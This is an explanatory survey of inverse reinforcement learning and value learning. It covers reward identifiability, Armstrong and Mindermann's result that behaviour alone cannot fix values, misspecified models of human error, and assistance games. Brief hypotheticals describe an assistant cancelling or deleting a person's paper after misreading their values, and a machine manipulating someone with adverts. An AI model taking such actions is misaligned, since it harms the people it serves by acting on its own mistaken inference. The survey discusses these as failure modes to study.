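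Suppose the study door jams, and anyone who tries it stays in the kitchen. If the person enjoys choosing the study, they will keep trying the door 73% of the time, and a household robot has no reason to mend it. If they enjoy being in the study, trying the door makes no difference, so they will try it half the time, and mending it would help them. The robot's designers can't tell which case is true from the person's behaviour before the door jammed.

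They could avoid this by attaching the reward to what actually happens. If the person earns 1 for moving into the study or staying there, a failed attempt earns nothing, and both reward functions again predict the same behaviour. In this form, potential shaping never changes which policies are best in any environment, as long as the discount factor stays the same. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, attach rewards to states and actions instead, and reach a stricter conclusion. A learned reward function is guaranteed to work when actions have new effects only if it matches the true one up to a constant.

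Attaching rewards to outcomes creates another ambiguity when the outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a bus is late half the time, and a commuter's choices show that taking it is worth 5 on average. The commuter may value a punctual bus at 10 and a late one at 0, but the reverse also averages 5. If the bus company then raises punctuality to 90%, the bus is worth 9 under the first reward function and 1 under the second. If walking is worth 4, a route planner will recommend the bus in the first case and walking in the second.

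Skalse and colleagues proved that the error has no upper limit. If the probabilities of the outcomes change, a reward function that fits all the old behaviour can assign any average value to the new situation. Values of −126.25 for a punctual bus and 136.25 for a late one still average 5 on the old service, but they average −100 on the improved one.

This is a worst case, and the designers have ways to avoid it. They could collect data from bus routes that differ in how punctual they are, or write into the prior that people dislike waiting. Both remedies work because the designers still know how the commuter turns values into choices.

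### One policy, many explanations

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner, their term for a behaviour model that contains all the person's biases and blind spots. The machine is given the person's exact policy and has to infer the reward function and the planner from it.

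For someone who always chooses tea over coffee, at least three accounts fit:

| Planner | Value of tea | Value of coffee | Predicted choice | Best drink to serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the better option | 1 | 0 | Tea | Tea |
| Anti-rational: picks the worse option | −1 | 0 | Tea | Coffee |
| Indifferent: picks tea whatever it is worth | 0 | 0 | Tea | Either |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function is compatible with every policy. For any policy, there is a planner that produces it regardless of the reward function, so that planner can be paired with any reward function.

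People who choose less consistently present the same problem. The predicted choices depend only on the product of β and the reward, so a β of −1 with the sign of every reward flipped predicts the same choices as a β of 1 with the original rewards. Without its designers' assumption that β was positive, the machine that watched someone choose coffee seven times out of ten could not have concluded that they liked coffee.

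An anti-rational person with reversed values behaves just like a rational person with the original ones, in every house and with every discount factor or deadline. More observation therefore can't distinguish the two, and neither can the methods that separated choosing the study from being in it.

The machine can't find a safe compromise either. Regret is the difference between what a policy achieves and the best it could have achieved. If each drink can be worth anything from −1 to 1, the worst possible regret is 2. A machine that tosses a coin between tea and coffee can still have an expected regret of 1, and no policy can guarantee less. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem by Everitt and others that, for any policy, some reward function makes its regret at least half the worst possible. Armstrong and Mindermann also compare the problem of inferring values from behaviour to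 David Hume's view that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption.

Behaviour is even harder to interpret when a machine can influence it. If the machine shows someone a manipulative advert and they buy a watch, they may now want the watch, or the advert may have led them to act against what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a machine overrides a person's reward function when it puts them in a situation where their behaviour leads to high regret. The machine must know the reward function before it can apply this test.

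### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

An anti-rational tea drinker is a strange hypothesis, and scientists usually deal with strange hypotheses by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. A prior based on this measure roughly halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of length. They argue in four steps that such a prior wouldn't find a person's values:

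1. Running a planner on a reward function produces a policy. A pair that fits the person therefore can't be much simpler than the person's policy.
2. A few extra lines of code can turn the policy into a degenerate pair, such as the indifferent planner with a reward of zero. Another is a planner that takes whichever action pays most immediately, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person would have done anyway. These pairs are about as simple as a fitting pair can be.
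3. Two minus signs turn the true pair into an anti-rational planner with the opposite values, so the prior barely distinguishes between them.
4. The pair that people would consider reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it also contains information about which actions are mistakes and how bad they are.

If the fourth step is right, the prior strongly favours the wrong answer. If a reasonable account is only 100 bits longer than a degenerate one, the odds against it are about 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, or a million trillion trillion to 1. Both accounts fit all the behaviour perfectly, so observing more of it never changes these odds.

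The first three steps are convincing for ordinary programming languages, where the extra operations are short. Someone could design a language in which a single symbol stands for the true account of a person's values, but they would already need to know that account.

Armstrong and Mindermann present the fourth step as a conjecture. One of their examples is anchoring, the effect of irrelevant information on people's judgements. In an experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of this bias would need to give its size for each product and each person. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, so any particular verdict adds information that the policy doesn't contain. After thousands of years of debate about rationality, nobody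 has found a simple rule for extracting values from behaviour.

This evidence supports the conjecture but doesn't prove it. The brain may pursue goals through imperfect planning, much as a chess program searches for positions with high scores. If so, the shortest program for a person's policy might contain the person's true goals, and a reasonable account would need no extra length. Even then, the degenerate accounts and the reversed values would be only slightly longer. Which account is shortest could depend on an arbitrary feature of the programming language, such as whether it has a built-in command for maximising or for minimising.

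Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann considered counting a program's running time as well as its length, but the indifferent planner is about as fast as the policy. Another suggestion is to require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This excludes the degenerate accounts above, but it doesn't exclude reversed values, or a mixture that uses one of those accounts on weekdays and the other at weekends.

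As Skalse and Abate describe it, the result applies when a machine learns the reward function and the behaviour model together from a single stream of data. The machine could still succeed if it had separate information about how people make mistakes.

### The easy goal inference problem

In his debate with Cannell, Christiano doubted that unlimited computing power and a perfect record of a person's behaviour would reveal their values. In his "easy goal inference problem", a machine has both, and the record is a complete table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. The machine only has to find a reasonable representation of roughly what the person wants. He thought the problem was still wide open, even for a person making simple decisions in a toy world.

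Suppose a machine has a record of a woman's chess games. If it copies her play, it will copy her blunders too. To play better on her behalf, it has to distinguish the queen she lost by accident from the pawn she gave up on purpose. If she loses to her seven-year-old daughter, it also has to determine whether she was trying to win.

A more accurate model doesn't help, because even a perfectly accurate one only reproduces the table of the person's actions. Christiano argued that a machine can do better than a person only with an explicit account of the person's mistakes, which specifies what to do differently. Predictive accuracy can't supply that account, because two accounts can give identical predictions but differ on which actions were mistakes.

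He thought simple error models were good enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people behave fairly rationally. He doubted these models would work for designing a city or running a company.

One proposed solution is to trust people's easy decisions more than their hard ones. Suppose someone will lose $1,000 unless they correctly say whether the billionth digit of π is even. They have to guess, and a wrong guess doesn't show that they wanted to lose the money. If you offer them $1,000, they will take it, and this is much better evidence of what they want. The approach is sensible, but it assumes that people usually get easy decisions right, and it needs a way to measure how hard each decision is. It could also go wrong with the smoker who wishes they could quit, since refusing a cigarette requires no difficult calculation.

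### Adding what behaviour can't show

People regularly work out what others want, and they often agree about when somebody is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to people too, so they must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. These assumptions concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative assumptions, and hope that a small number of them, combined with enough data, would let a machine work out what people want too.

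Some useful normative assumptions are very short. "People usually choose what they prefer" excludes the anti-rational tea drinker, but it would also give the wrong answer for the habitual coffee drinker who prefers tea on reflection. It is easy to write a general rule that excludes absurd explanations, but much harder to write one that deals correctly with habits, temptation and false beliefs. These are the cases in which a person would benefit most from a machine that inferred their values correctly.

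Evidence about how a person reaches decisions could help show what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only four tens would beat her, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls. She may want money and infer from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and infer from his confidence that he has the four tens. These two reward functions are exact opposites, but both explain her call.

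Her decision procedure would distinguish them. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. But to use this evidence, an observer has to know which part of the procedure represents her chance of winning, and while a programmer may have labelled that variable in a program, nobody has labelled it in a brain. Sotala's proposal that values encode the brain's value function would give neuroscientists something to look for, but treating what they found as the person's values would be another normative assumption.

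Brain evidence could also reveal desires that never affect what a person does. Someone might always suppress a wish to leave their job, for example, and never mention it. Even a complete record of behaviour would miss the wish, but finding it wouldn't show that a machine should act on it.

Asking people what they regret is easier, and if a smoker says they wish they could quit, a machine has good reason to treat their smoking as a mistake. But reports of regret help only if the designers add a rule that gives some statements more authority than actions, because speech is also behaviour and Christiano's table already includes everything the person would say.

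This is probably the most practical of the three approaches, because people can explain distinctions that would be very hard to infer from their actions. The rule would still need exceptions. People sometimes regret a sensible bet because they were unlucky, or say they regret something out of politeness. Their views about their own choices can also change. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which the order of the questions affected how people assessed their own values. They also cite work by Slovic and Tversky on the Allais paradox, in which many people's choices between gambles conflict with expected utility theory. Participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after the researchers argued for one answer, so a machine would have received different reports of their mistakes before and after that conversation.

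### Are there stable preferences to find?

Everything so far has assumed that a person has a fixed reward function, even if it is hard to find. The experiment with social security numbers casts doubt on this. The irrelevant digits may have distorted each participant's true price for chocolate, or participants may have had no particular price in mind until somebody asked, and the digits helped to set it. In the second case, there is no true price for a machine to recover. Christiano similarly suggested that progress in cognitive science might show that the question of what a person really wants isn't well defined.

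In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) go further and reject the assumption that preferences adequately represent human values, partly because people may hold values that they can't compare on a single scale. They propose that AI systems instead follow standards appropriate to their social roles, such as that of a general-purpose assistant.

The objection is stronger for some values than for others. People want to avoid burning their hands however the question is phrased, and Pittsburgh's taxi drivers chose their routes regularly enough for IRL to predict them fairly well. Ambitious value learning also has to cover questions that people have never settled, such as how much privacy they would give up for safety in a city that doesn't exist yet. Their answers to these questions could easily depend on the order in which they hear the arguments.

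If an IRL program's hypothesis space contains only fixed reward functions, it will select the one that best fits the person's behaviour and treat any change of mind as an error. Designers could include reward functions that change over time, but they would then have to specify which changes count as learning and which as manipulation. Alternatively, they could stop looking for a hidden reward function and define a person's values as whatever the person would conclude after careful reflection, but they would still have to decide what information the person receives, who presents it and when the reflection ends.

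## What happens when the model of human error is wrong, and can it be learned?

Designers can recover most of what matters about a person's reward function if they know exactly how that person turns values into actions, but nothing if they know nothing about that link. In practice they have a roughly correct behaviour model, such as the Boltzmann formula with a guessed β, and some of its details will be wrong. Skalse and Abate cite Orsini and colleagues, who found detectable differences between human data and data generated by the standard models. Researchers disagree about how much such errors should worry designers.

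### Actions, information and plans

Steinhardt and Evans describe three things a learner can get wrong about a person, one of which is what the person is able to do. If somebody climbs the stairs because the lift is broken, a learner that assumes the lift was working may conclude that they enjoy the climb. Video makes this harder. In footage of two pilots, the action that matters may be a nod or a slight nudge of the controls, and it may happen between frames.

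A learner can also be wrong about what the person knows. If someone keeps forgetting a password and resetting it, a learner that assumes perfect memory may infer that they want to reset it. If someone takes a drug widely known to be ineffective, the preferences a learner should infer depend on whether the person believes it works, picked up the wrong pill, or wants the side effects.

Long-term plans are the remaining difficulty. A student may read course notes online most days, and internet companies record this. They are less likely to have a record of the exam or the internship it led to, so a learner could conclude that the student reads the notes for pleasure. Most available data also consists of short snapshots of many people. Steinhardt and Evans compare this to opinion polls. If a candidate's support rises by 2 points after a speech, 2% of voters may have switched to her, or 6% may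 have switched to her and 4% away.

They also simulated a learner with the wrong model of a procrastinator. Alice has nine days to write a paper. The work has a utility of -1 for her whenever she does it, and the reward for finishing shrinks very slightly each day. A rational agent would write the paper on the first day or never, but Alice writes it on the last day. One learner assumes that she is rational apart from random noise. After watching her wait for six days, it is very confident that the paper isn't worth the work to her, and an assistant acting on that estimate might cancel the paper. When she finally writes it, the learner attributes her choices mostly to noise, and its estimate returns to roughly where it started. A second learner allows for hyperbolic discounting and never becomes confident that the paper isn't worth the work to her.

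### Which errors each model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the three most common behaviour models can tolerate. They considered a learner with unlimited data that finds a reward function under which its assumed model produces exactly the observed behaviour. They then asked whether this reward function is guaranteed to agree with the person's real one when the person follows a different model. Agreement meant either that the two reward functions have the same best policies or, under a stricter standard, that they rank all policies in the same order.

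| Assumed model | Errors tolerated under the weaker standard | Errors tolerated under the stricter standard |
|---|---|---|
| The person always acts optimally | None | None, and it can fail even when the model is right |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, as long as every action has some chance and the best actions are always the most likely | A wrong value of β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but they have no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

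Maximum causal entropy is a version of the maximum-entropy model for environments with uncertain outcomes. It describes a person who maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices varied.

For example, suppose somebody likes tea best, then water, then coffee. They choose tea half the time, but the office always has a pot of coffee on, so they take coffee 30% of the time and water 20%. A Boltzmann learner correctly infers that tea is best. But it wrongly infers that they prefer coffee to water, so it would recommend coffee when there is no tea.

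The Boltzmann model therefore allows for much more error than the assumption that people are optimal, which treats every slip as a preference. But it still fails in some familiar cases where a person's most frequent choice is the wrong one, such as the habitual coffee drinker, or Alice, who waits on eight days out of nine when she should be working.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong transition function, which describes what each action leads to. Skalse and Abate found the result for discounting surprising, since researchers often choose a discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. They noted that they had required exact agreement. They expected the learned reward function to rank policies in a similar way if the assumed discount factor was close to the real one, but a year later they showed that this isn't guaranteed.

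### The cupboard problem

Suppose clearing out a cupboard gives a person a reward of −89 now and 100 an hour later. They discount each hour by a factor of 0.88, so the job is worth −89 + 88 = −1 to them, and by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 they do it 27% of the time. The designers know the later reward but assume a discount factor of 0.9. The job must still be worth −1 to explain the 27%, so their learner infers an immediate reward of −91.

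An error of only 2 in 89 completely reverses the ranking of policies in this small world if the machine goes on using 0.9. The machine's reward function then implies that the job isn't worth doing, while the person's real costs and benefits at the same rate imply that it is.

Skalse and Abate measure the error in a learned reward function on a scale from 0, when it ranks all policies the same way as the true one, to 1, when it ranks them in reverse. Most pairs of unrelated reward functions are near 0.5. They proved that a learner that uses one of the standard models can't guarantee an error below 0.5 if its discount factor is even slightly wrong. This holds in every environment where actions make some difference to what happens next.

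The same is true of errors about the outcomes of actions. In the example of the unreliable bus, one reward function that fitted the commuter's behaviour assigned −126.25 to a punctual bus and 136.25 to a late one, for an average of 5. That average assumed the bus was late exactly half the time. If the bus is actually punctual 52% of the time, the average falls to −0.25.

They also prove a more negative result about small errors in observed behaviour. If a behaviour model is continuous, so that small changes in rewards produce small changes in behaviour, then a small error in the observed policy can lead to a reward function that ranks policies in almost exactly the reverse order. Someone who values tea at 0.01 more than coffee picks tea 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference picks it 49.75% of the time. A learner could easily confuse these two people, though serving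 either of them the wrong drink would do little harm. Excluding people who are nearly indifferent to everything doesn't remove the problem. With a discount factor of 0.9, penalties of 89.99 and 90.01 for the cupboard produce the same two percentages, even though the rewards involved are large.

All of these are worst cases. The cupboard example works only because the cost and benefit are nearly equal. If the cost were 5 and the benefit 10, the learner would infer a cost of 5.2, and doing the job would be better under both the true and the inferred reward functions. The error scale also doesn't measure how much is at stake. A wrong decision about the cupboard loses the person 1 point, but it counts as the largest possible error because it is the only decision in that world. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that designers might avoid some of these results by ruling out the reward functions that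 cause them, provided they don't rule out the true one. The designers would have to build that restriction into the hand-written prior.

### When a better model gives better rewards

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they began with a negative result. Suppose a learner watches a person set a dial anywhere between 0 and 1. The person likes low settings when an unknown number θ, also between 0 and 1, is near 0, and high settings when it is near 1. The learner assumes Boltzmann rationality, sees the person choose 1, and infers that θ is near 1.

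The person's θ is actually near 0, but they are about a billion times more likely than the formula predicts to choose a setting within a tiny interval around 1. The interval can be so narrow that they almost never choose a setting in it, so the Boltzmann model still describes their behaviour almost perfectly. But if they do choose one, the learner gets their values about as wrong as possible.

Hong and colleagues proved that when actions are continuous, there is always a possible person who would cause a very large error in the inferred rewards, even though the behaviour model's error for that person stays within the designers' limit in every situation. This holds for any data and any limit, and every action in the data would be the one that person was most likely to take.

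Their positive result rules out such people with an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, the probability of an observed action must have a single peak as the reward parameters vary, and its logarithm must fall away from the peak at least as steeply as a certain curve. A number c sets how steep that is. Under this assumption:

expected squared error in the rewards ≤ (2/c) × D

D is the KL divergence between the person's real behaviour and what the model predicts for someone with their values, averaged over the situations they encounter.

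The reasoning is easiest to follow with unlimited data:

1. The learner chooses the rewards that make the person's behaviour most likely under its model.
2. The true rewards fit less well than a perfect description of the person would, and the gap is exactly D.
3. The learner's chosen rewards can't fit better than a perfect description, so they beat the true rewards by at most D.
4. By log-concavity, true rewards at a distance d from the chosen ones must fit worse by at least (c/2) × d². So (c/2) × d² is at most D.

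Suppose θ now stands for how much more a person values tea than coffee, and designers limit it to between −2 and 2. Under the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, c is about 0.105, and someone whose θ is 1 should choose tea 73% of the time. If they choose it 70% of the time instead, D is 0.0024 and the bound on the squared error is about 0.05. The learner infers a θ of 0.85, so the squared error is 0.02. The habitual coffee drinker also has a θ of 1 but chooses tea only 30% of the time. D is then 0.402 and the bound is 7.7, which is loose enough to allow a complete reversal. The learner infers a θ of −0.85, which reverses the person's preference.

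So the bound keeps the error small for people whose behaviour is close to the model, but allows large errors for people with strong habits. The bound is on the squared error, so halving D reduces the limit on the error itself by only about 30%.

The two results are compatible. In the negative result, an adversary picks the person after seeing the data and puts the quirk where the data are. The positive result averages over the data that a person would produce, and the person with the odd dial setting would almost never produce the misleading choice. That person's quirk also violates log-concavity, because it exists only when θ is below 0.001.

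Log-concavity often seems reasonable, but Hong and colleagues found an ordinary case where it fails. The assumption holds when somebody already prefers chocolate to vanilla, because making chocolate more rewarding won't make them switch. But on a grid of nine squares, moving up from the centre is the best choice when an unknown reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, and a bad choice in between. They warn that somebody who relied on the bound when the assumption was false could make catastrophically bad inferences without knowing it.

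Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true in practice. Their other objection is that Hong and colleagues measure errors by the squared distance between reward parameters, which can miss differences that affect decisions. In the cupboard example, costs of 89 and 91 are close together but lead to opposite decisions. Hong and colleagues recognise both limitations. They measure the distance between rewards because nobody knows in advance where a machine will use them, and some environments will magnify even a tiny difference.

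Hong and colleagues show that D grows at most in proportion to an error in the discount factor, but the constant of proportionality can be large. For a task with two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and a true discount factor of 0.88 that the designers assume is 0.9, their formula gives an upper limit of 6.7 for D. This is more than 16 times the habitual coffee drinker's figure, so the guarantee is true but nearly useless. The actual value of D may be far smaller than the limit, but only experiments can show whether it is.

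### Lava, landers and ten human pilots

Hong and colleagues ran several experiments. In the simplest, a simulated person crosses a small grid containing lava, and 30% of moves slip in the wrong direction. The person can stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or continue to a goal worth 3. The learner has to infer what the goal is worth, and it assumes the person knows how often moves slip and plans far ahead. One kind of simulated person underestimates the slipping and heads for the goal when the waypoint is the better choice. Another is short-sighted and settles for the waypoint. Hong and colleagues made each bias gradually stronger on three versions of the grid.

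The next tests used Lunar Lander, a game in which a player fires engines to land a spacecraft on a pad. The learner had to infer the pad's location from how the player flew. Some simulated players misjudged how much power they needed to move sideways, and others had not finished learning the game. In all these tests, the error in the inferred reward grew at most in proportion to the error in the behaviour model, so small modelling errors did not produce sudden large mistakes.

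In the last experiment, ten people played the game. They tended to underestimate gravity and crash before flying far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate them and treated it as the true human policy. They gave the learner a series of behaviour models, starting with a near-perfect player and mixing in more of the imitation each time. The closer the model came to the imitation, the more accurately the learner located the pad.

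This is encouraging evidence about ordinary biases in small tasks, but each task had only one unknown number, so rewards couldn't trade off against each other as the benefit and drawback of the cupboard did. The human experiment was also designed so that the final model in the series was exactly right. Psychologists who improve a model of human behaviour have no guarantee that each change brings it closer to the truth, because correcting one bias could make the model worse if that bias had been cancelling out another.

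### Options the person never considered

A learner can model correctly how people choose but be wrong about which options they were choosing from. In Freedman, Shah and Dragan's *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2020), a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging because she hasn't noticed the cheaper, bigger packet beside it. A robot that assumes she compared the two infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

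If she noticed only the flashy packet, the robot can learn nothing about her preferences from her choice, because she would certainly have made it under any reward function. A robot that assumes she saw both packets, and that the one she prefers has a reward 1 higher than the other, multiplies the odds that she prefers the flashy packet by 2.72. After ten such trips, a robot that started at even odds puts them at 22,000 to 1. If she would really prefer the cheap packet, the robot's model gives her choice of the flashy one a probability of 27%, so D is 1.3, a large error by Hong and colleagues' measure.

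Freedman and colleagues tested errors of this kind on four simulated grids with lava and a goal. A simulated person picked the best route from a limited set, and a robot inferred the person's rewards while assuming a different set. They measured regret as how much less reward the robot earned than a robot that knew the right set, so negative regret means the mistake happened to help.

| The robot's error | Could the person choose the best option? | Mean regret |
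|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some of the person's options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds options that the person lacked | Yes | −0.04 |
| Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds options that the person lacked | No | 0.228 |
| Does both | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most errors didn't change what the robot did. The average in the bottom row comes from a few very bad cases, with a maximum regret of 24.7. These happen when the person's choice is the worst of the options the robot thinks they had. Suppose somebody has only two routes, both long and full of lava, and takes the slightly better one. If the robot has left out the other route and added several short, safe ones, it will infer that the person prefers long routes and lava.

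The top two rows mirror each other exactly, and Freedman and colleagues prove why. If the person would pick the same option from either set, swapping the two sets turns a harmful error into an equally helpful one. When both errors are equally likely, their effects cancel out on average. Nothing suggests that designers' real mistakes come in such balanced pairs, so the proof is better evidence that some errors are harmless than that errors are harmless in general.

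Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming that people have more options rather than fewer, since this makes the worst row less likely. This doesn't help the shopper, whose robot has already assumed too many options. It also wouldn't have helped in their test of a more realistic bias, in which the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, perhaps because "goal" suggests an ending. The best route avoided the lava and never reached the goal, so the person demonstrated a long route through lava instead. The robot assumed they had rejected the safer route and learned badly wrong values, with a regret of 0.666.

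Designers can also misjudge why a person is acting. Freedman and colleagues cite work by Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan on robots that are wrong about how much a person is trying to teach them. Someone may walk all the way round the room to show a robot that the rug is delicate. If the robot assumes this is just how they get to the door, it will overestimate how much they care about the rug. A robot that assumes every action is a lesson may make the opposite mistake and treat the way they step around a chair as instruction.

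### Learning how people plan

Since designers can't list every human error, they might let a machine learn the errors from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tries this. In its example, a graduate student starts a paper a month before it is due, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A learner that accounts for the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long tasks take, can attribute the missed deadline to that error. A learner that allows only for hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and could then delete the paper so that the student can write it again.

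Shah and colleagues replaced the assumed behaviour model with a neural network that produces a policy from a map and a reward function. If the rewards are known, the learner adjusts the network until the policy matches the person's behaviour. If the network is already good, the learner keeps it fixed and adjusts the rewards instead.

When both are unknown, the learner faces the problem that every reward function fits every policy, given a suitable planner. Shah and colleagues therefore had to add assumptions. Both of their algorithms assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. Beyond that, they differ:

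- The known-rewards algorithm assumes that designers know what the person wants in some tasks. It trains the network on those tasks and then uses it to infer rewards in the others.
- The near-optimal algorithm assumes that the person plans fairly well. It first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, and then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person.

They tested the algorithms on 12 kinds of simulated people in small mazes. Some were optimal, some gave in to temptation or planned around it, some could see only nearby rewards, and some overestimated or underestimated how reliably their moves would work. Each kind had a version with Boltzmann noise and one without. For every kind, the learner was given behaviour from 8,000 mazes, and the known-rewards algorithm was also given the rewards for 7,000 of them.

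Shah and colleagues then planned as well as possible with the inferred rewards, and measured how much of the available true reward this earned. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network to imitate an optimal or a Boltzmann-rational person and left it unchanged. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Simulated person | Assume optimality | Assume Boltzmann | Known-rewards algorithm | Near-optimal algorithm |
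|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |
| Gives in to temptation | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 |
| Gives in to temptation, with noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 |
| Overconfident, with noise | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 |
| Boltzmann-rational | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 |

On average, learning the planner earned 7 to 10 percentage points more than assuming Boltzmann rationality, but the gain was uneven. For a noisy person who gives in to temptation, the known-rewards algorithm did far better than the Boltzmann assumption, while the near-optimal algorithm did slightly worse.

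But the network was a poor planner. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planning calculation that assumed near-optimal behaviour, they recovered 98.1% of the reward for an optimal person, compared with 86.9% for the known-rewards algorithm. The exact calculation also recovered 96.1% for a person who gives in to temptation, although it made no allowance for temptation. It failed badly on some of the noisy people, recovering only 8.7% for the Boltzmann-rational one. Where its assumption was roughly right, using a network lost more reward than learning the person's biases gained. This was one network design from 2019, and Shah and colleagues expected better ones to make the approach more practical.

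In another test, they removed the starting point from the near-optimal algorithm, so that the network and the rewards were learned together from scratch. This version recovered only 2.6% of the reward for every kind of simulated person, yet it was the best at predicting behaviour. In new mazes with the same rewards and different walls, it predicted an optimal person's actions correctly 72.4% of the time, compared with 63.6% for the version with the starting point. The network had apparently learned to predict the behaviour without using the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann's indifferent planner, which picks tea whatever tea is worth, is an extreme form of the same outcome.

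### Where the missing assumption comes from

To use the known-rewards algorithm on real people, designers would need tasks in which they already knew what those people wanted, such as a game that pays volunteers for points. But Shah and colleagues think people probably have different biases in different tasks, because they rely on rules of thumb that suit each one. A model of how someone plans in a maze might therefore be of little use for predicting how they plan a career.

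The near-optimal algorithm avoids this requirement by assuming that people are already fairly good at getting what they want. That assumption is more plausible for someone taking a short walk than for a smoker who wants to quit. Shah and colleagues conclude that, for the foreseeable future, designers will need to compromise by writing down the biases they know about and leaving part of the model to be learned from data.

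According to Hong and colleagues, Reddy and colleagues also took this approach in 2018. Reddy's learner inferred a person's mistaken beliefs about how the world responds to their actions, and this improved the inferred rewards. Hong and colleagues also cite a finding by Chan, Critch and Dragan that a person with a known bias can reveal more about their rewards than an optimal person does. Consistent with this, Shah and colleagues' known-rewards algorithm recovered 98.5% of the reward for noisy people who gave in to temptation, and 91.4% for equally noisy people with no other bias. This may be because someone who stops for a small reward on the way to a large one shows that they value the small one too.

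Abdel Sadek and colleagues' 2026 theory about people who are still learning how to get what they want also needs an assumption of this kind. Their learner doesn't have to know which mistakes a person makes along the way, as long as the person eventually becomes good at getting what they want. That could hold for the people who crashed the lunar lander, who might well have improved with practice, but it doesn't hold for a smoker who has been trying to quit for thirty years.

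## Does it help if the machine stays uncertain and can ask?

A smoker who has spent thirty years trying to quit can simply say so. The learners in the road and maze studies couldn't use a statement like that, because they watched first and acted afterwards, and nobody could correct them in between. Stuart Russell wants machines to keep learning what people want while they work for them. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) gives three principles for designing such machines:

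1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. The ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour.

The third principle nearly defines IRL, as long as behaviour includes giving orders, answering questions and reaching for an off switch. The first two principles mean that the machine always treats what it has learned as an estimate of somebody else's goal.

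### The assistance game

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned these ideas into a formal model, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. They started from two flaws in ordinary IRL. A robot that learned and adopted the reward function of someone who wants coffee every morning would want coffee for itself. IRL also assumes that the person acts as if the robot weren't there, and so doesn't try to teach it. Someone who just makes coffee efficiently never shows the robot where the spare coffee is or what happens if the pot stays on the hotplate.

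An assistance game has two players, a person and a machine. It begins by drawing a starting state and a value of θ from a prior. θ stands for whatever the machine doesn't know about the person's goal, such as the weights in a reward function. The person sees θ and the machine doesn't. At each step both players see the state s, the person chooses an action a_H, the machine chooses an action a_R, and both receive the same reward:

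R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

The best pair of policies maximizes the expected discounted sum of these rewards. Knowing more about θ helps the machine get more reward, so nobody has to program it to be curious, and the person has a reason to teach it.

For example, suppose a person can make two items, each either a paperclip or a staple. A robot watches, and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52, and the robot starts with a uniform prior over θ between 0 and 1. A person who ignores the robot will make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot infers that θ is between 0.5 and 1, estimates it at 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8 to this person. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.04, but the robot learns that they value the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

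Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the best pair of policies for a person and a robot does not, in general, have the person act as an expert would alone. Designers should therefore expect people to exaggerate and demonstrate for the machine's benefit. But a robot that misjudges how much somebody is trying to teach it can learn the wrong values. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a robot helps a person build one of two shapes out of blocks. What it learns from one block depends on the whole policy it assumes the person is following, including where they would have put the block if they had wanted the other shape.

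The best pair of policies is also hard to calculate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simplified the problem by proving that the machine can base its decisions on only the current state and its belief about θ. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the calculation by an exponential factor and removed the assumption that the person is rational. Both results describe two players who could have agreed on their policies in advance. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) covers players who meet repeatedly, and gives efficient algorithms that each can use to learn a near-optimal policy. Real people are unlikely to follow either the agreed policy or the algorithm exactly.

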